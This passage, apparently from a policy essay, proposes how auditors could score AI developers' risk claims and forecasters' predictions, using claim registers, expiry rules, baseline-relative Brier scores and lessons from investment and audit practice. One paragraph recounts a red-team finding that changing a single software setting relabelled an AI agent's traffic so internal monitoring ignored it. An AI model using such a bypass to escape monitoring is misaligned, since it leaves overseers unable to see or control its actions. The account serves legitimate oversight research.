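Less is known about how well models would extract claims from documents. Bosse and colleagues' system wrote new questions inspired by news articles and company forecasts, so its results don't show how many claims a model would overlook in a long system card. Auditors could measure this by having a person and a model search the same documents and comparing their lists. They should also keep the original wording next to each extracted claim, because a model that rewrites "should reduce the risk" as "will reduce the risk" has created a claim the developer never made.

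An older model may be the better choice for compiling the list of past claims. People who do this often know which claims failed, and that can affect what they include and how they divide it into separate claims. A model whose training data ended before the outcomes contains no information about them, provided that the auditors also cut off its web access.

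## What rules would labs and forecasters have to accept?

A random audit can sample only claims that someone has listed, and its graders may need evidence that the developer would rather keep private. Developers could resolve both problems in advance by accepting standing rules for scoring. Investment managers have worked under such rules for decades, because they too can show clients the good results and leave out the rest.

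### How investment funds dealt with the problem

Hedge funds choose whether to report their returns to commercial databases. Funds that do badly tend to close and stop reporting, so the average return of the remaining funds is higher than the average for all funds. William Fung and David Hsieh estimated this *survivorship bias* in 2000 at 3 percentage points a year for 1994–1998. Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha put it at 4.4 points for 1996–2003.

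Funds also tend to join a database after a good run, and add their earlier returns when they do. This *backfill bias* raised average returns by 1.4 points a year in Fung and Hsieh's data. Malkiel and Saha, using a different comparison, found that backfilled returns were more than 5 points a year higher than returns that funds reported at the time. Some selection lowers the average instead, since a successful fund may stop reporting once it no longer wants new investors.

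An AI developer could backfill a claim register in the same way. Suppose the developer in the running example joins with its 96 scored claims, of which 84 held, and then registers 100 new ones, of which 70 hold. Its record will be 154 out of 196, or 79%, although only 70% of all its claims held, both before and after it joined. A register should therefore count only claims made after a developer joins, unless auditors have listed and sampled the older ones.

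The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), which the CFA Institute maintains, address both biases. Adopting them is voluntary, but a firm that does must apply them throughout its business. It must include every fee-paying portfolio it manages at its own discretion in at least one *composite*, a group of portfolios with a similar strategy. The results of closed portfolios stay in the composite's history. A new adopter must show at least five years of results, or all of them if the firm or composite is younger, and build up to ten years.

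Under equivalent rules, an AI developer couldn't register claims about only its safest model, and claims about retired models would stay on its record. GIPS lets managers leave a portfolio out of a composite if the client's restrictions prevent them from following the strategy, so they have a reason to describe a poor performer that way. A developer would have the same reason to call an awkward claim untestable, so someone else should decide which claims are untestable.

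Outside verification under GIPS is optional and covers a firm's procedures, not the accuracy of a particular figure. Still, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has penalised firms that falsely claimed to follow the standards.

### Which parts already exist

Most of the parts of a scoring regime exist somewhere, though many of them only outside AI.

| Rule | Closest existing practice | Still a proposal |
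|---|---|---|
| Developers register every risk claim with the model version it describes | Reuel and colleagues' public record of test results | A register of claims about risk |
| Every claim has an expiry date | Safety certificates in other industries | Expiry dates on developers' claims |
| An outside body scores each claim when it expires | Forecasting tournaments | A standing duty for developers |
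| Auditors with confidential access check random claims | Random tax and election audits; METR's access to Anthropic | Random draws from a developer's claims |
| Developers publish the number of unscored claims | GIPS' rule on including all portfolios | The same rule for risk claims |
| Forecasters list and score every prediction | The State of AI Report's scorecard | General use by forecasters |
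| Reviewers compare forecasters only on shared questions | Some Metaculus comparisons | The same rule outside tournaments |

The register could follow Reuel and colleagues' system, which extracts most of its information from existing sources because, they note, developers and evaluators have seldom taken up forms they must fill in by hand. But extraction can't recover unpublished details. In their record, where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had given 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat the test and developers 0.0%. The register would therefore have to make a few fields compulsory, above all the model version, the deadline and the resolution rule.

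### When a claim expires

*Frontier AI Auditing* says that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. That is sensible for deciding whether to rely on a conclusion today. On a track record, however, a developer that expects a claim to fail could avoid a recorded failure by updating the model so that the claim lapses first.

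Auditors should score a claim for the time it was in force. Suppose a developer gives a 90% chance that a model will cause no serious incident in 12 months, then replaces the model after five. If the risk was spread evenly over the year, the claim implied a chance of 0.9^(5/12), or 95.7%, of no serious incident in those five months, and auditors can score that figure.

Some claims will still reach their deadline without a verdict, and the label they get should depend on the reason:

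- *Void*: a stated condition never came about, such as the release of a model.
- *Undecidable*: the graders had the evidence but couldn't agree what the wording meant.
- *Lapsed*: the developer withheld evidence, skipped the test or removed the thing that the claim was about.

Scorers should leave void claims out of the hit rate but publish how many there were. Lapsed claims should count as failures, because otherwise a lab or forecaster that expected to miss would do best to withhold the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason, and that the company be able to take the dispute to arbitration. Undecidable claims should also count as failures if the developer wrote them, since it could have worded them more clearly.

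Suppose auditors grade 160 of the developer's 200 claims and find that 118 held. Another 24 lapsed and 16 were void. Leaving out all 40 gives a hit rate of 74%. Counting the lapsed claims as failures and leaving out only the void ones gives 118/184, or 64%. That is below the true 70%, but the developer can correct it by handing over the evidence.

### Easy claims and grave claims

A developer can fill its register with claims that nobody doubts. Scoring each claim against a *baseline forecast* removes most of the benefit of doing this. Several outsiders give their own probabilities for the claim without seeing the developer's. The developer's gain is the Brier score of the outsiders' median probability minus the developer's Brier score.

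In the earlier example, 90 of the developer's 100 routine claims held. If the developer and the outsiders all give each claim a 90% chance, both score 0.09 and the developer gains nothing. Of its 100 novel claims, 50 held, and outsiders who give each a 50% chance score 0.25. If the developer correctly gives 50 of these claims an 80% chance and the other 50 a 20% chance, it scores 0.16 and gains 0.09 per claim. It therefore earns credit only for the novel claims.

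Weather forecasters often divide by the baseline's score instead of subtracting from it. This is harmless when applied to the average over a large set, but dividing claim by claim would encourage dishonest forecasts. Suppose the baseline for an event is 5%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes an error count 361 times as much when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the chance is 10% would get the best expected score by stating about 0.03%. Subtraction avoids this because it only shifts the developer's score by an amount the developer can't affect.

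A developer scored against a baseline of outside forecasters gains more when those forecasters know less. It could keep a test result secret, register a claim based on it and easily beat them. Some of the baseline forecasters should therefore have the same confidential access as the auditors. The choice of baseline also has to be fixed before the results are in, because it can determine whether forecasts look good, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts.

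The remaining choice is how much extra weight to give high-stakes claims. In the random audit example, 8 of the 20 high-stakes claims held up, as did an estimated 132 of the other 180. Counting each high-stakes claim five times gives an overall hit rate of 61%, and counting it ten times gives 56%. Neither weight is obviously right, so it is better to publish separate hit rates, 40% for high-stakes claims and 73% for the rest, and to have outsiders assign each claim to a group on the day the developer registers it.

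### Rules for forecasters

Forecasters would need simpler rules than labs, because most of them have no confidential evidence. They would keep a public, dated list of predictions with probabilities and deadlines, and score every entry.

Revised forecasts need their own scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance for eleven months and 95% in the twelfth, when it is plainly about to happen. Scoring only the last forecast gives an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. Averaging over the year gives 0.74, which better reflects how useful the forecasts were.

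Two forecasters should be compared only on questions that both answered, using forecasts made at about the same date. Suppose Ana has a mean Brier score of 0.08 over 100 mostly easy questions and Ben has 0.20 over 100 hard ones. On the 20 questions that both answered, Ana scores 0.22 and Ben 0.18. Ben did better on those questions, although 20 are too few to be sure that he is the better forecaster.

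### Who could run it

Scorers need to see how a developer's systems work, because documents can be wrong. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the employee found that changing one software setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that the monitoring system ignored it. A reviewer who read only the paperwork could easily have accepted a claim that the system covered all of the company's agents.

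*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators get the same access as a company's own risk staff, and a reason whenever the company refuses a request. Anthropic has moved in this direction, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the team has six researchers with company laptops and office space.

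*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels of assurance, the two highest of which are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's word. At the second, they gather direct evidence over several months and can detect cherry-picked test results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Even with good access, a scoring body that started now could therefore catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not determined fraud.

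*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes, as one option, an exit clause that lets a developer block an evaluator's findings as long as the public learns the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but it would bring back selective scoring. If six of ten reviews are favourable and the developer blocks three of the other four, readers will see six favourable reviews out of seven. A scoring regime should have no exit clause. Where one exists, readers should treat a blocked review as unfavourable.

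Developers can also be selective by choosing when to hold reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that they may commission one-off reviews mainly when they expect good news. Expiry dates on reviews would take that decision away from them.

**Editorial control and redaction.** Under the terms Сизов quotes, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms would suit a scoring body well. But three weeks later, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research speed under terms that still let the company redact any non-public information.

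*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default. At a minimum, a scoring body should forbid developers from redacting a verdict, though they may redact the evidence for it.

**Payment.** The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron had been paying it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Making the fee independent of the result is not enough to keep an auditor impartial, because the auditor may still hope for more work. Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but *Frontier AI Auditing* finds too little evidence to recommend any of these.

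A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some reason to prefer a common fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors whom factories chose and paid often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers assigned auditors to other factories at random, paid those auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show the effect of payment alone. A levy with random assignment would copy most of that design. Insurers also want accurate estimates, but mainly of losses they might have to pay for, which leaves out the worst catastrophes.

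**Independence.** *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Rules fixed in advance reduce the problem of social ties, since a friendly grader has less room to be generous when the claim is "at most 2 of 50 attempts". Waiting periods before an evaluator can join a developer would also help.

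The problem of revocable authority cannot be adequately solved while the arrangement is voluntary. Bank examiners can stay even if the bank wants them to leave, because the law puts them there. Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor only checks whether they comply with the act, not whether their safety claims came true.

METR would also have a conflict of interest as a scorer, because it makes risk claims of its own. If METR later scored Anthropic's claim that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, it would be grading a judgement it shared. The register should also include evaluators' conclusions, and a separate body should score them.

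### Would developers just say less?

Scoring discourages specific claims. A developer could make fewer claims or vaguer ones, and the public might end up knowing less than before. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies' claims about their safeguards are already often vague, which is one reason outsiders have rarely been able to verify them. The public may therefore have less information to lose than this objection assumes, but it could still lose some.

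The best way to keep developers from gaining by silence or vague wording is to let outsiders choose both the topics and the wording of the claims. The scoring body would write each claim so that it can be resolved, and the developer would have to give a probability. A developer could still copy the expected baseline, but it would gain nothing, and everyone could see that it had told them nothing new.

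A scoring scheme works only if developers have to take part. If it is voluntary, those that expect poor scores will stay out, like hedge funds with bad returns. Governments could require participation from companies that want public contracts, which is how *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to encourage audits.

No rule protects informal candour, so a researcher who writes worried blog posts may stop if auditors start grading them. It seems best to score only official documents and statements by senior executives. Companies could then move some of their assurances into other employees' posts, but silencing those employees would be worse. Independent forecasters can refuse to keep a list, and the only penalty is that readers may trust them less.

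### Liability, leaks and cost

A company that registers a 10% chance of serious misuse creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which a victim's lawyer would quote after an incident. Stating predictions as probabilities gives the company some protection against a charge of lying, since a claim made with 90% confidence can turn out wrong without having been dishonest. But it also makes it harder for the company to deny that the harm was foreseeable.

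American securities law offers a partial model. Since 1995 it has protected many companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong, if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings or lawsuits by people injured by a product. A similar law for registered claims could stop courts from treating a failed forecast as proof of fault, while still letting victims sue over what the company did. Until a legislature passes one, a company's lawyers will have good reason to advise against registering candid probabilities.

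Leaks are easier to deal with. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that disclosure could help attackers or AI models themselves get around safeguards, or push competitors to move faster. They suggest publishing high-level summaries, delaying some details and giving the most sensitive ones only to regulators or trusted outsiders. A register could publish a sensitive claim's general topic, stakes, expiry date and verdict while the text stays on the developer's premises. Keeping every company's sealed claims in one office would create an obvious target for spies.

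Even a bare entry can give rivals information. If a developer suddenly registers twelve sealed claims about biology, rivals will guess that its new model has become better at biology. Publishing new entries in quarterly batches would make such guesses less reliable but wouldn't prevent them. That schedule would fit with California's SB 53, under which developers already send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI.

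*Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that its lowest level of audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. Baseline forecasts would add to the cost, since five outsiders who each spend 15 minutes on each of 200 claims need 250 hours in total. Leading developers can afford this, but a start-up might not be able to, so the full rules should apply only to the most capable models.

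Skilled people are scarcer than money. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised organisations. Grading old claims takes time away from their search for new dangers. Random sampling limits how much time they lose, and ordinary forecasters can grade most low-stakes claims.

### Would scoring reward caution over insight?

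A forecaster who always repeats the baseline neither gains nor loses, while one who departs from it for good reason gains on average. If the baseline is r and the true probability is q, a forecaster who states q can expect to gain (q − r)². For example, correctly giving 30% to an event that others put at 5% has an expected gain of 0.0625.

But this forecaster will usually look wrong. The event fails to happen 70% of the time, and the forecaster then loses 0.0875. When it does happen, the forecaster gains 0.4125. The chance of being ahead is therefore only 30% after one such forecast, but it rises to 89% after 20 independent ones. Reviewers should wait for a few dozen shared questions before they rank anyone, and any prize should depend on the total gain, because a prize for first place alone would encourage reckless forecasts.

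That reply covers people who make many unusual forecasts, but not someone who contributes a single new idea. The first person to describe a danger may estimate its probability badly and still do more good than everyone who later forecasts it well, and no scoring rule gives adequate credit for raising the question. A register could record who proposed each question and how many others went on to use it, though popular questions are not always important.
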